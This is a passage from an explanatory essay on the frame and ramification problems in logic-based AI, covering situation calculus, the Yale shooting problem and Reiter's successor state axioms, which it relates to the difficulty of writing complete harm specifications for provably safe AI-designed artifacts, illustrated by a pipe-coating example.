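# The frame, ramification and qualification problems and the specification of harms from AI-designed artifacts

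## Background: proofs about designs and logics of action

The frame, ramification and qualification problems arise when people try to describe actions in formal logic. They concern, respectively, what an action leaves unchanged, what it causes indirectly, and the conditions under which it works as described. All three grew out of work that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes published in 1969. The same problems may now matter for proving that AI-designed artifacts are safe. People increasingly ask AI systems to design materials, drugs, programs and machines, and some researchers propose requiring a mathematical proof of safety with each design. Somebody must then state formally what the design must not cause, and that task looks much like the one McCarthy and Hayes found difficult.

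### What a proof about a design establishes

Suppose an AI system only answers questions. When engineers ask it for a design, it returns the design with a proof certificate, a proof that a simple program can check step by step. The engineers build the design only if the proof passes. Nobody has to trust the system, because the program can check the proof mechanically, however hard it was to find, and a false step fails the check whoever wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue on these grounds that people can require safety proofs even from AI systems whose workings nobody understands, and can rely on the proofs whether or not the systems share human aims.

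An accepted certificate establishes something narrower than "this design is safe". Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which sets out a research programme built on such guarantees, describe a proof that an AI system or its output satisfies a specification relative to a world model, meaning a mathematical description of the surroundings. Write D for the design, S for the specification and W for the world model. The proof then shows that

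W and D together imply S.

The proof shows that in every course of events that W allows, if people build and use D, then S holds. If the engineers change the recipe (D), the requirements (S) or the assumptions about the surroundings (W), they need a new proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a world model is necessary because without one people can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, and they usually care about outcomes. If the output is a chemical formula, for example, the chemical may poison people only when it is used in a pipe, in contact with water, over twenty years. They add that the world model need not be complete, since the detail it needs depends on the specification. That is reasonable, because no model is complete, but it means that if the specification leaves something out, the world model may leave it out too, and the proof will still be valid.

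Suppose a water company asks such a system for a coating for the inside of drinking-water pipes. The company's engineers specify that the coating must stop the pipe wall from corroding and that five metals (say lead, copper, nickel, cadmium and chromium) must stay below their limits in the water. The world model covers the chemistry of the water, its temperature and flow, and the way the coating ages. The system returns a recipe and a certificate, and the checker accepts the certificate. Suppose also that the chemistry in the world model is accurate. Bacteria can live on the walls of water pipes, but the specification does not mention them, so the certificate would be the same whether or not they could grow on this coating.

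The company in this story got both things it asked for, and nobody made an error of logic. In 1989 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a program's specification as a "firewall" between two concerns, in a passage that *Engineering and Software Engineering* quotes and disputes. The "correctness problem" is how to design something that meets the specification, and the "pleasantness problem" is whether a thing that meets it is the thing we would like to have. A proof certificate settles the correctness problem but leaves the pleasantness problem to whoever wrote the specification.

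### What people have learned from verified software

People have the most experience with proofs of this kind in software, where the wrong program can easily satisfy a specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that has to sort a list. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification's author forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and the verifier cannot detect the omission because it receives only the specification, not the request behind it. The paper's test set for the verification language Dafny includes 182 pairs in which the formal contract does not match the English request, and all of them pass verification. The underlying benchmark's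 builders chose pairs that pass despite the mismatch, so the figure shows that verification cannot catch such mismatches, but not how often they occur in practice.

Lahiri (2026) reports a more telling case in *Intent Formalization*, in which human experts missed the gap. A language model had written a two-line specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required the result to contain only elements that occur in both inputs, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong", but the empty list always satisfies it. The specification should also have required the result to contain every element that occurs in both inputs.

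An automated test found the error by taking inputs with known correct outputs, altering the outputs, and counting how many of the altered ones the specification rejected. This works when somebody knows the correct outputs and can guess which wrong ones are worth trying. Lahiri concedes that, in general, only the user can settle whether a specification is right. For the coating, one of the altered outputs would have to be a pipe full of bacteria, and an engineer who thought of that case would probably have mentioned bacteria in the specification already.

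The tool that Amster and colleagues built instead uses one language model to translate the specification back into plain English without access to the original request, and a second to compare the translation with the request. The tool scores between 88 and 93 per cent across four formal languages, averaging the share of faithful pairs it accepts and the share of faulty pairs it catches. It helps catch specifications that are narrower than the request. But if the water company asked in plain English for a coating that stops corrosion and keeps five metals at low levels, the two texts would agree and the tool would flag nothing. If the company asked for a "safe" coating, the tool might well flag a mismatch, but somebody would still have to work out what else safety requires.

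A proved design can still go wrong in two places, its specification and its world model. The best-known verified system is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the innermost part of an operating system) with machine-checked proofs that run from its specification down to the binary code. These proofs rule out classes of common programming errors, such as buffer overflows. The project's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind them, including that only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory directly. A network card with direct access could overwrite the kernel, so anyone who attaches such a device has to verify its driver as well. The project also warns that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties do not capture.

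In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that we could not sleep more easily even if all such systems were proved correct. People build a system around a model of the problem, and a mathematical proof does not cover the relation between the model and the world. Ladkin calls this conclusion drastic, and seL4 gives his complaint some support, since a proof with a published list of assumptions removes many faults and lets engineers concentrate on the places where faults remain. But the list includes only what somebody thought of, such as direct memory access. The water company's list would have omitted bacteria because nobody there thought of them.

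### Situations, fluents and actions

Deciding what to put into a formal description of the world was a central problem for logic-based AI from its beginnings. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed a program that would act by deduction, so that people could improve its behaviour by telling it things, even if they knew little or nothing about how it worked. Such a program can combine a statement of fact with everything it already has and draw conclusions that nobody typed in, whereas an order makes a machine do only one thing. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) described a program that looks for a course of action, proves that it will reach the goal, and carries it out.

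They also described a simpler relative, the "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me". People present it with the steps of a proof, and it checks them without searching for anything itself. Once it has verified the proof, it acts. The water company is in much the same position. The AI system supplies the proof, the company's checker verifies the steps, and the company then lines its pipes.

McCarthy and Hayes meant to write these proofs in the situation calculus. A *situation* is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so users of the calculus give only some facts about it, using *fluents*. A fluent is a function of situations, or more loosely any fact or quantity that can change from one situation to the next. For instance, raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s, and height(b, s) is the height of object b in s. An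 *action* leads from one situation to another, and result(p, a, s) is the situation that results when person p performs action a in situation s.

Their example of a rule about an action concerns a person p, a key k and a safe f:

has(p, k, s) ∧ fits(k, f) ∧ at(p, f, s) → open(f, result(p, opens(f, k), s))

The sign ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". If in situation s the person has the key, the key fits the safe and the person is at the safe, then in the situation that results from opening the safe with that key, the safe is open. The conditions to the left of the arrow are the *preconditions* of the action, and the part to the right is its *effect*. Given the three facts about some starting situation, a program can prove, before anyone touches the safe, that the action will open it. The term fits(k, f) doesn't include a situation. Whoever wrote the rule decided that a key that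 fits will always fit, and nobody can say in this language that the lock has rusted since yesterday. Such choices are easy to overlook because they look like mere notation.

The pipe coating can be written in the same form. The action is a crew lining pipe w with coating c. A dry pipe wall might be a precondition, and a lined pipe is the effect. The amount of lead in the water, lead(w, s), is a fluent, and so are the amounts of the other four metals and the rate of corrosion. The engineers' requirements become a harm specification, which is a formal statement of the effects that the coating must not cause. Under this specification, in every situation s that can follow the lining, lead(w, s) must be below its limit, copper(w, s) below its limit, and so on.

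This description can fail to limit bacteria in two ways. First, its vocabulary (the fluents and actions it can mention) may contain no fluent for bacteria, so nobody can use it to state, prove or refute anything about them. Second, the world model may include a fluent bacteria(w, s), and even a rule that its value rises after the lining, while the specification sets no limit on it. The certificate is equally valid in both cases, but in the second a careful reader could derive the harm from the company's own model.

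### Reading what a list leaves out

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named two ways of reading a list of facts. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement counts as false if it does not follow from the stated facts. A traveller who finds no 9.15 train to the coast in the timetable makes this assumption in concluding that no such train runs. Under the open-world assumption, a statement that does not follow from the stated facts is merely unknown, as in ordinary logic. A doctor who finds no penicillin allergy in a patient's record should make this second assumption, since the patient may have an allergy that nobody has discovered.

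Reiter illustrates the difference with a small example of four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database records that a teaches A and B, that b teaches B, and that c teaches C. If we ask who does not teach B, the expected answer is c and d. Under the open-world assumption we cannot name anyone, because no entry rules out that c or d teaches B. To get the expected answer, we would have to add every negative fact by hand. Here there are eight, against four positive ones, and in realistic databases the negative facts far outnumber the positive. The closed-world assumption supplies all the negative facts automatically.

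It does so at a price, which Reiter states plainly: the assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain. Where that knowledge is missing it can even produce contradictions. Suppose a medical record notes that a patient is allergic to penicillin or to sulfa drugs, and the doctors do not know which. Nobody can derive the first allergy from the record, so the closed reading denies it. Nobody can derive the second either, so the closed reading denies that too, and now it contradicts the record. (Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database whose entries are all plain facts or rules of a simple if-then form.)

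Imielinski (1999), reviewing Reiter's paper, called the two readings equally reasonable. That is true in the abstract, but one can usually tell which reading fits a particular list by asking where the list came from. A timetable is complete because the railway decides which trains run and then publishes its decision. A list of a patient's allergies may be incomplete, since the doctor who writes it doesn't decide which allergies the patient has.

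A harm specification is like the timetable when it tells the designer what to do, because the company decides what it requires and the AI system has no other requirements to meet. It is like the medical record when it describes what could hurt the people who drink the water, because it may leave some harms out. Someone who reads the certificate and concludes that the coating is safe has assumed that the specification lists every harm.

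McCarthy and Hayes also ran into lists with no natural end when they tried to write down everything an action leaves unchanged and everything that might stop it from working. Stating what a design must not cause may be the same problem or only resemble it. McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program to conclude that most things stay as they were, which is usually true. The water company wants to rule out changes that would hurt somebody, so it must decide which changes count as harm as well as predict which ones will happen.

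## The frame problem and its solutions in logic

### The telephone proof

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem while trying to prove that one person could telephone another. Person p looks up q's number in the telephone book and then dials it. They wrote seven premises. Five describe the starting situation, s0: p has a telephone book, q appears in it, q is at home, p has a certain object, and that object is a telephone. The other two are rules giving the effects of the actions. Anyone who has a telephone book and looks up somebody who appears in it will know that person's number. Anyone who has a telephone and dials the number of a person who is at home will get into conversation with that person.

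The proof fails at the second action. Let s1 be the situation after p has looked up the number. The rule about dialling applies in s1 only if q is at home in s1 and p has the telephone in s1, but the premises state both facts only for s0. A conclusion follows deductively only if it holds in every case the premises allow, and these premises allow a case in which q goes out, or p's telephone disappears, while p looks up the number.

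McCarthy and Hayes got the proof to work by rewriting the rule about looking up a number. In the new version, if q is at some place and p has some object beforehand, then afterwards q is still at that place, p still has that object, and p knows the number. They called the additions "quite ad hoc", and the additions cover very little beyond this one call. If p wanted to ring a third person next, the rule would also have to mention where that person was. The rule doesn't need a clause saying that the number stays the same, because phone-number(q), like fits(k, f) in the rule about the safe, has no situation argument.

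### Counting the frame axioms

A *frame axiom* states that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes saw that plans with several steps would need a great many of them. They estimated that people might have to write down mn frame axioms for n actions and m fluents.

For the water company, suppose that the world model has ten kinds of action, such as lining a pipe, stripping off an old lining, flushing the pipe and adding chlorine. Suppose also that it has fifty fluents, among them the amounts of the five metals, the rate of corrosion, the temperature and the kind of coating on the wall. That makes 10 × 50 = 500 pairs of an action and a fluent. If each action changes three fluents, 30 of these pairs are effects and the other 470 each need a frame axiom. One of them, leaving out the person who acts, might be

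coating(w, result(flush(w), s)) = coating(w, s)

which means that flushing pipe w leaves its coating as it was. An engineer who adds a fifty-first fluent has to go through all ten actions again.

One person could write 470 such axioms in a week, but McCarthy (1987), in *The Frame Problem Today*, was concerned with a general database of common sense, which would cover so many actions and properties that writing the axioms would be infeasible. He also thought it must be unnecessary, because people are not conscious of knowing large numbers of such facts and leave them out when they tell somebody what an action does. For example, people explaining how to use a telephone book don't add that the telephone will stay where it is.

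The labour of writing frame axioms is only part of the problem. Soutchanski (2025) points out in *Introduction to Situation Calculus* that whoever writes the axioms has to think of every one, and a program then has to reason efficiently with all of them. A missing frame axiom is at least noticeable, because the proof fails, as it did for the telephone call, and the writer looks for the reason.

McCarthy and Hayes's first remedy gave the problem its name. They proposed attaching a number of fluents to a *frame* and describing each action by the fluents it changes, with the rest presumed unchanged. The model was the assignment statement in a programming language. The statement

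location(p) := y

gives the variable location(p) the value y and leaves every other variable alone. A person may be unable to get to y, so they replaced y by a function, tryfor(y, x), which has the value y if p can get there from x and otherwise the value x. People who write specifications for programs use much the same device today and call it a frame condition.

With frames, the water company needs ten descriptions, one for each action, instead of 470 frame axioms. McCarthy later explained that the word "frame" came from the co-ordinate frames of geometry, and that "persistence problem" might have been a better name. He had also come to think the notation was too rigid for a common-sense database that people would keep extending. The 1969 paper already mentions the difficulty that parts of a situation that change independently in some circumstances depend on each other in others.

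### Assuming that nothing else changes

McCarthy and Hayes had a second idea, which they warned "may prove useless" in the form they gave it. They added the words *normally*, *consistent* and *probably* to their logic. If something normally holds and is consistent with everything said so far, the program may conclude that it probably holds. They introduced this method to deal with the many things that might prevent a telephone call, but remarked that it might also deal with many of the problems that had led them to frames.

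Most later work started from this second idea. Its usual form is the common sense law of inertia, a rule of thumb that an action leaves a fluent unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains why this law can't simply be added to classical logic. In classical logic, a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one, whereas the law has an open-ended list of exceptions, each of which removes a conclusion. For example, we would conclude that moving a chair leaves its colour unchanged, but not after learning that the chair was moved into a pot of paint. The law therefore needs *non-monotonic* reasoning, in which people may withdraw a conclusion when they learn something new.

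Raymond Reiter proposed the *frame default* in 1980, and Lifschitz explains it with a small example in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*. Alice is in a room, and Bob and Carol are not. Bob enters. From the rule that whoever enters a room is then in it, we can deduce that Bob is in the room, but not that Alice still is or that Carol still isn't. The frame default lets us conclude that someone who was in the room before the action is still there afterwards, provided that this is consistent to assume. A matching default for people who were outside lets us conclude that Carol is still outside. It doesn't apply to Bob, because assuming that he is still outside would contradict what we have already deduced.

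Whether something is "consistent to assume" depends on what else a reasoner has concluded, possibly by using other defaults. Two defaults can block each other, so that applying either one first prevents the other from applying. Reiter's theory then has two *extensions*, or coherent sets of conclusions. A cautious reasoner accepts only the conclusions that belong to both.

McCarthy's version, *circumscription*, works with one special predicate, AB, for "abnormal". Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, state its law of inertia as follows, where T(f, s) means that fact f is true in situation s:

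T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → T(f, result(e, s))

A single axiom covers every fact and every event: if fact f is true in situation s, and f is not abnormal with respect to event e in s, then f is still true after e. Further axioms state the known exceptions, for example that being awake is abnormal with respect to going to sleep. These axioms do not imply that anything is normal, so circumscription makes AB, the set of abnormal cases, as small as the axioms allow.

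In logic, a *model* of the axioms is a way things could go that makes every axiom true (a different sense from "world model"). A model's set of abnormalities is as small as the axioms allow if no item can be removed from it without breaking an axiom, even by changing other facts to suit. Such a model is called *minimal*, and the reasoner draws the conclusions that hold in all the minimal models. Lifschitz recounts that this method failed to give the answers McCarthy had hoped for in the case of toy blocks that people move and paint, where moving a block should not change any colours and painting it should not change any positions.

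### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, showed what goes wrong with a story much simpler than the blocks. A person, whom later writers call Fred, is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while, and shoots Fred. They wrote four axioms:

1. Fred is alive in S0.
2. After a load event, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded in s, then shooting in s makes Fred dead, and Fred's being alive is abnormal with respect to shooting in s.
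4. Normal facts persist, as in the law of inertia above.

Loading leads from S0 to S1, waiting from S1 to S2, and shooting from S2 to S3. No axiom mentions waiting, which is meant to be a period in which nothing of interest happens. Anyone who hears the story expects Fred to be dead in S3.

We can reach that conclusion by working forwards. Nothing requires Fred's being alive to be abnormal with respect to loading, so we assume that it is normal, and he is alive in S1. The gun is loaded in S1 by axiom 2. Nothing has to be abnormal with respect to waiting, so we assume that in S2 Fred is still alive and the gun is still loaded. Axiom 3 then applies, and Fred is dead in S3. The only abnormality is that Fred stops being alive when the gun is fired.

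We can also reason backward from the shooting. Nothing so far requires Fred's being alive to be abnormal with respect to the shooting in S2, so we assume that it is normal. By axiom 3, a loaded gun would make it abnormal, so the gun is not loaded in S2. But the gun is loaded in S1 by axiom 2, so by axiom 4 its being loaded must be abnormal with respect to waiting. In this story, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives, which also involves one abnormality.

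| Situation | Event just before | Intended model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | none | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| S1 | load | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| S2 | wait | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| S3 | shoot | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| Abnormality | | Fred's being alive, when shot | The gun's being loaded, during the wait |

Both models are minimal, because every model of this course of events contains at least one abnormality and these two contain exactly one each. If the gun is loaded in S2, axiom 3 produces an abnormality when somebody shoots. If it isn't, axiom 4 produces one during the wait. Circumscription excludes some implausible models, such as those in which Fred dies during the wait, since his death then would be a further abnormality on top of one of the other two. But it does not rule out either model in the table,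 so we can conclude only that Fred is alive or dead in S3.

Hanks and McDermott got the same result when they replaced circumscription with Reiter's default logic, and with a third non-monotonic logic that McDermott had helped devise. They also got it with a different formal treatment of time. We prefer the first story because we make our assumptions in the order that events happen, and the rule "as few abnormalities as possible" has no condition about order.

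They discuss Yoav Shoham's repair, which is to prefer the models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. Fred then dies, because a change at the shooting comes later than a change during the wait. But they note that this preference is not right in general. If several years passed between the loading and the shot, one might reasonably think that the gun was no longer loaded. In a similar example from Henry Kautz, somebody parks a car and later finds it gone, and the preference would date the theft to the last possible moment for no good reason.

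Vladimir Lifschitz wrote a preference for late changes into a new form of circumscription. Hanks and McDermott objected that somebody first had to work out the right conclusions by other means and then find an axiom that produced them, so the axiom explained nothing. Later repairs partly support their objection. Andrew Baker (1989) allowed the minimisation to vary which situation results from an action, instead of which facts hold in a given situation. Vo and Foo (2011), in *Reasoning about Action*, report that Baker's method works on the shooting story, but only with extra axioms about which situations exist, and they conclude that the right way to circumscribe depends on the domain.

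Reiter's frame default held up better than most people expected at the time. Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott had tested a different theory, a translation of McCarthy's abnormalities into default logic. The unwanted story also depends on using axiom 3 backwards, to infer from Fred's survival that the gun was not loaded. Hudson Turner (1997) blocked that step by writing the effects of actions as rules of inference, which lead from the loaded gun to Fred's death and cannot run in reverse. By then researchers had noticed that rules in the programming language Prolog behave like Reiter's defaults, and Lifschitz shows a six-line program that correctly answers that Bob and Alice are in the room. Vo and Foo see a drawback in Turner's approach, because if somebody finds Fred alive, we do want to infer that the gun was not loaded.

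### Reiter's successor state axioms

A second group of researchers gave up general principles about change and worked from the effects of actions, which are what people actually write down when they build such theories. If a theory lists every effect of every action, a simple procedure can produce all the frame axioms from that list, in classical logic and without defaults. Vo and Foo trace the parts of this idea to Edwin Pednault, Andrew Haas and Lenhart Schubert. Reiter combined them in 1991 in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, whose subtitle begins "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)".

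The derivation has four steps and is easiest to follow for a single fluent. Let lined(w, s) mean that pipe w has an intact lining in situation s. Suppose lining a pipe with some coating c makes the fluent true, and stripping the pipe or replacing it with a bare one makes it false.

The first step, as Soutchanski presents it, is to collect all the effects on the fluent into two statements, one for the actions that make it true and one for the actions that make it false:

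∃c (a = line(w, c)) → lined(w, result(a, s))

a = strip(w) ∨ a = replace(w) → ¬lined(w, result(a, s))

Here ∃c means "for some c", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The variable a stands for any action. So far the formula is only a rearrangement of what was already there.

In the second step the author adds something new, the assumption that these two statements list every way in which the fluent can change. If the pipe was unlined before action a and lined after it, then somebody lined it. If it was lined before and unlined after, then somebody stripped or replaced it:

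¬lined(w, s) ∧ lined(w, result(a, s)) → ∃c (a = line(w, c))

lined(w, s) ∧ ¬lined(w, result(a, s)) → a = strip(w) ∨ a = replace(w)

Researchers call these *explanation closure axioms*, because they close the list of possible explanations for a change.

The third step is to turn the second of these round. If the pipe was lined, and a is neither stripping nor replacing, then the pipe is still lined:

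lined(w, s) ∧ a ≠ strip(w) ∧ a ≠ replace(w) → lined(w, result(a, s))

This is a frame axiom, and because a stands for any action, this one axiom replaces separate axioms for flushing, adding chlorine, opening a valve and so on.

In the fourth step everything goes into one statement, with ↔ for "if and only if":

lined(w, result(a, s)) ↔ ∃c (a = line(w, c)) ∨ (lined(w, s) ∧ a ≠ strip(w) ∧ a ≠ replace(w))

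This is the *successor state axiom* for the fluent. In general, write γ⁺(a, s) for the condition under which action a makes fluent F true in situation s, and γ⁻(a, s) for the condition under which it makes F false. Then

F(result(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

F holds after an action if the action makes it true, or if it held before and the action does not make it false. The author must check that no action can make F both true and false at once.

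Quantities, such as the amount of lead, work in the same way. The value after an action is v if the action sets it to v, or if it was v before and the action does not change it.

The method rules out the unwanted shooting story with two rules. The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it or it was loaded before. Fred is alive after an action if and only if he was alive before and the action was not shooting with a loaded gun. Loading makes the gun loaded in S1, waiting leaves it loaded in S2, and shooting kills Fred, so he is dead in S3. The gun cannot become unloaded during the wait because the first rule includes no action that unloads it.

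Soutchanski counts one successor state axiom for each fluent and one precondition axiom for each action, so m + n in all, or 50 + 10 = 60 for the pipes. He compares this with up to 2mn explicit frame axioms, or 1,000. That is twice McCarthy and Hayes's figure of 500 because he uses two axioms for each pair of an action and a true-or-false fluent. One says that the action leaves the fluent true if it was true, and the other that it leaves it false if it was false. McCarthy and Hayes counted a single condition for each pair, that the action does not change the fluent's value. A quantity like the amount of lead needs only one equation, so 500 is the better estimate for a model made up mostly of quantities.

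Soutchanski's total of m + n leaves out some routine axioms. A program can conclude that flushing leaves the lining intact only if an axiom states that flushing and stripping are different actions. Ten kinds of action require 45 such axioms, one for each pair, and up to ten more to state that, for example, lining one pipe is a different action from lining another. A program can generate all of these from a list of names. The sixty axioms also vary in length, since each must mention every action that affects its fluent. The method is compact because, in most domains, few actions affect any one fluent.

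Non-monotonic reasoning, which had seemed unavoidable, has moved out of the logic and into the writing of the axioms. Suppose an engineer learns that sandblasting also removes a lining. Adding that as a premise would produce a contradiction, because the successor state axiom already implies that sandblasting leaves the lining intact. The engineer has to add this effect to the list of effects and generate the axiom again.

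### What the solution assumes

Reiter's method rests on the second step of the derivation, which Pednault called the *causal completeness assumption*. Vo and Foo state it as the assumption that the effect axioms "specify all the causal laws relating the action A and the fluent F". This is a closed-world assumption about causes, meaning that a fluent can change only in the ways the theory lists.

The method also assumes a fixed vocabulary. The axioms cover "any action a", but a theory can include specific information only about actions that have names in it. Brachman and Levesque (2005) list this among the limits of the basic situation calculus, which allows only known actions and excludes hidden outside ones. In such a theory, bacteria can get into a pipe only as the result of a named action.

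Both assumptions are harmless in the shooting story because Hanks and McDermott made it up and can decide what unloads the gun, whereas what puts bacteria on the wall of a pipe isn't up to the engineers.

Suppose that this time the engineers do think of bacteria. They add a fluent colonised(w, s), which means that bacteria live on the wall of pipe w, and require that it never be true. They know one action that colonises a clean pipe, which is letting in untreated river water, and one that clears it, which is adding chlorine. The successor state axiom is

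colonised(w, result(a, s)) ↔ a = admit-river-water(w) ∨ (colonised(w, s) ∧ a ≠ chlorinate(w))

Suppose a clean pipe is lined with the new coating. Lining is a different action from letting in river water, and the pipe was not colonised before, so it is not colonised afterwards. The proof is valid and the checker accepts it, but nobody has studied whether bacteria grow on this coating. The conclusion follows because lining is missing from the list of causes.

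In this example the vocabulary includes the harm and the specification forbids it, but the certificate is still no more reliable than the list of causes. With explicit frame axioms, somebody would have had to write down that lining a pipe with this coating does not lead to bacteria living on it, and might have asked how anyone knew. An engineer who had to write hundreds of such axioms would probably not stop to ask. But the proof would have failed without the axiom, whereas under causal completeness a gap in the engineers' knowledge helps the proof succeed.

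Schubert, who devised the explanation closure axioms in the form that Reiter used, suggests in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* that the approach may ultimately fall short because there is no uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents in a given domain. He thought probabilistic methods looked promising for this. Vo and Foo add that solutions in classical logic assume that actions always succeed. If Fred turns out to be alive after all, Reiter's axioms for the shooting story contradict the observation and do not let us revise our belief about the gun.

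### In what sense the problem is solved

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an article revised in 2016, calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", citing Lifschitz's retrospective and Murray Shanahan's 1997 book *Solving the Frame Problem: A Mathematical Investigation of the Common Sense Law of Inertia*. Lifschitz claims success for one approach, Reiter's frame default. He says developments in computer science "eventually exonerated" it and made it a basis for important applications.

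The claim is sound for the technical problem, which Lifschitz defines as describing a changing domain without explicitly specifying which conditions an action leaves unaffected. The encyclopedia adds that the solutions are adequate for research in logic-based AI. Someone who knows the effects of every action can now describe only those effects, and a program will correctly infer what stays the same. The technical problem never included how that person learns the effects. It also never included the question that the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor later discussed under the same name, which is how a thinker can tell which facts are relevant to an action.

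Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, divides the technical frame problem into a *representational* problem, which is how to write the non-effects of actions briefly, and an *inferential* one, which is how to reason with them efficiently. He grants that successor state axioms solve the first. But a program that uses them to find out whether a pipe is still lined after a hundred actions may have to check that none of the hundred stripped the lining, one action at a time, and then do the same for the next fluent. His fluent calculus addresses this by treating the state as a single object and specifying what each action removes from it and adds to it. The event calculus, another well-known alternative, describes events on a time line and treats a fluent as keeping its value until some event ends it.

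Soutchanski lists further restrictions covered by Reiter's "sometimes". The basic method handles only actions that happen one at a time, take no time and have definite results, so it cannot describe the toss of a coin or the slow ageing of a coating. Later versions relax several of these limits. Soutchanski calls another restriction "a strong assumption", namely that the author must already have worked out all the indirect effects of each action and written them in as direct ones. For a lined pipe, these would include any effect of the coating on the water and any effect of the changed water on the taps.

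## The ramification problem: indirect effects

Reiter's method requires an author to work out an action's indirect effects beforehand, and these can form a long chain. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) gives the example of somebody who toggles a switch. The only direct effect is that the switch moves, but a lamp may then go out, somebody may run into a chair in the dark, the chair may fall into a television set, and the imploding television may set off the fire alarm. The *ramification problem* is how to represent such effects without writing each one into the action's description.

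Solutions to the frame problem assume that a fluent keeps its value unless a listed effect changes it. If the list contains only direct effects, this assumption gives wrong answers. A program that lists only the switch's movement as an effect of toggling will infer that the lamp is still on.

Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, credit Finger with the name "ramification problem". Thielscher points out that Finger's 1987 thesis addressed a slightly different problem. Finger used the logical consequences of a goal, which he called ramifications, to narrow a planner's search.

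In principle, an author could write every indirect effect into the description of each action. Thielscher gives the example of a main switch that serves n circuits, each with its own switch and lamp. The effect of toggling the main switch depends on the positions of all n + 1 switches, so the author needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ separate laws for this one action, or 2,048 for ten circuits. If an electrician later adds another dependency, the author may have to rewrite all of them. It would be much easier to state once how each lamp depends on its switches and have a program derive the indirect effects.

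### Two latches and a suitcase

Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, argued that ordinary statements of such dependencies are too weak for this purpose. His best-known example is a suitcase with two latches, which springs open when both are up:

up(left, s) ∧ up(right, s) → open(s)

This is a *state constraint*, a statement that holds in every possible situation. Suppose the left latch is up, the right latch is down and the case is closed. Somebody lifts the right latch. The only direct effect is that the right latch is now up. There are four possibilities for the other two facts.

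| Left latch | Case | Changes besides the right latch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | closed | none | breaks the constraint |
| up | open | the case opens | possible |
| down | closed | the left latch drops | possible |
| down | open | the left latch drops and the case opens | possible, but changes more than necessary |

Assuming that nothing else changes gives the top row, which contradicts the constraint. The natural repair is to allow as few further changes as the constraint requires. This rules out the bottom row, which has every change in the row above it and one more. But it leaves two outcomes with one extra change each, and in one of them lifting the right latch makes the left latch drop.

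The constraint rules out neither of them because in classical logic it has no direction. "If both latches are up, the case is open" is equivalent to "if the right latch is up and the case is closed, the left latch is down". Someone who sees a closed case with its right latch up can correctly infer that the left latch is down, but the closed case doesn't cause the latch to be down. Thielscher calls this *evidential* information and distinguishes it from information about causes.

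### Choosing the nearest world

Ginsberg and Smith proposed treating the result of an action as the nearest possible world in which the action's direct effects hold. Their procedure adds the direct effects to a list of facts about the current situation. If the list becomes inconsistent, the procedure removes as few facts as it can to restore consistency, but it never removes state constraints or other facts that the author has marked as protected.

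One of Ginsberg and Smith's examples is a room with two ventilation ducts in the floor. An object standing on a duct blocks it, and the room becomes stuffy if both are blocked. Winslett, in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, considers a version in which a newspaper lies on one duct and somebody moves a television onto the other. In one of the two nearest worlds, the newspaper stays put and the room becomes stuffy, and in the other, the newspaper flies off its duct and the air stays fresh. In such cases, Ginsberg and Smith keep only the facts that hold in every nearest world. Winslett objects that the program would then lose information with each ambiguous action.

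She also found that the answer depends on the wording of the list. If the list leaves out the fact that the room is not stuffy, which follows from the rest, the second world disappears. Her own method removes this dependence by comparing situations instead of lists of sentences. But when somebody takes the television off one of two blocked ducts, her method still allows six outcomes, and in five of them something else moves as well. For example, a magazine may land on the freed duct and keep the room stuffy.

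To get the sensible outcome, Winslett has the method avoid changes of location even when that means changing stuffiness. This also works for the suitcase if someone declares that latches resist change more than the case does. In both examples, a person supplied the missing physics as a preference. Thielscher adds that some fluents don't fit into such a ranking. A switch usually changes only when somebody moves it, but a relay can also move it, and then the switch's position is an indirect effect, like the light of a lamp.

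### Rules with a direction

Lin instead added causation to the situation calculus explicitly. In his notation, Caused(p, v, s) means that something, which he leaves unspecified, causes fluent p to have the truth value v in situation s. His rule for the suitcase is, in essence,

up(left, s) ∧ up(right, s) → Caused(open, true, s)

We also assume that anything caused to be true is true, and that a fluent keeps its value unless something causes it to change. After somebody lifts the right latch, the left latch stays up because nothing causes it to drop. Both latches are then up, which causes the case to be open. We can still infer from a closed case that the latches are not both up, but this inference provides no cause for the left latch to drop, so it cannot explain a change.

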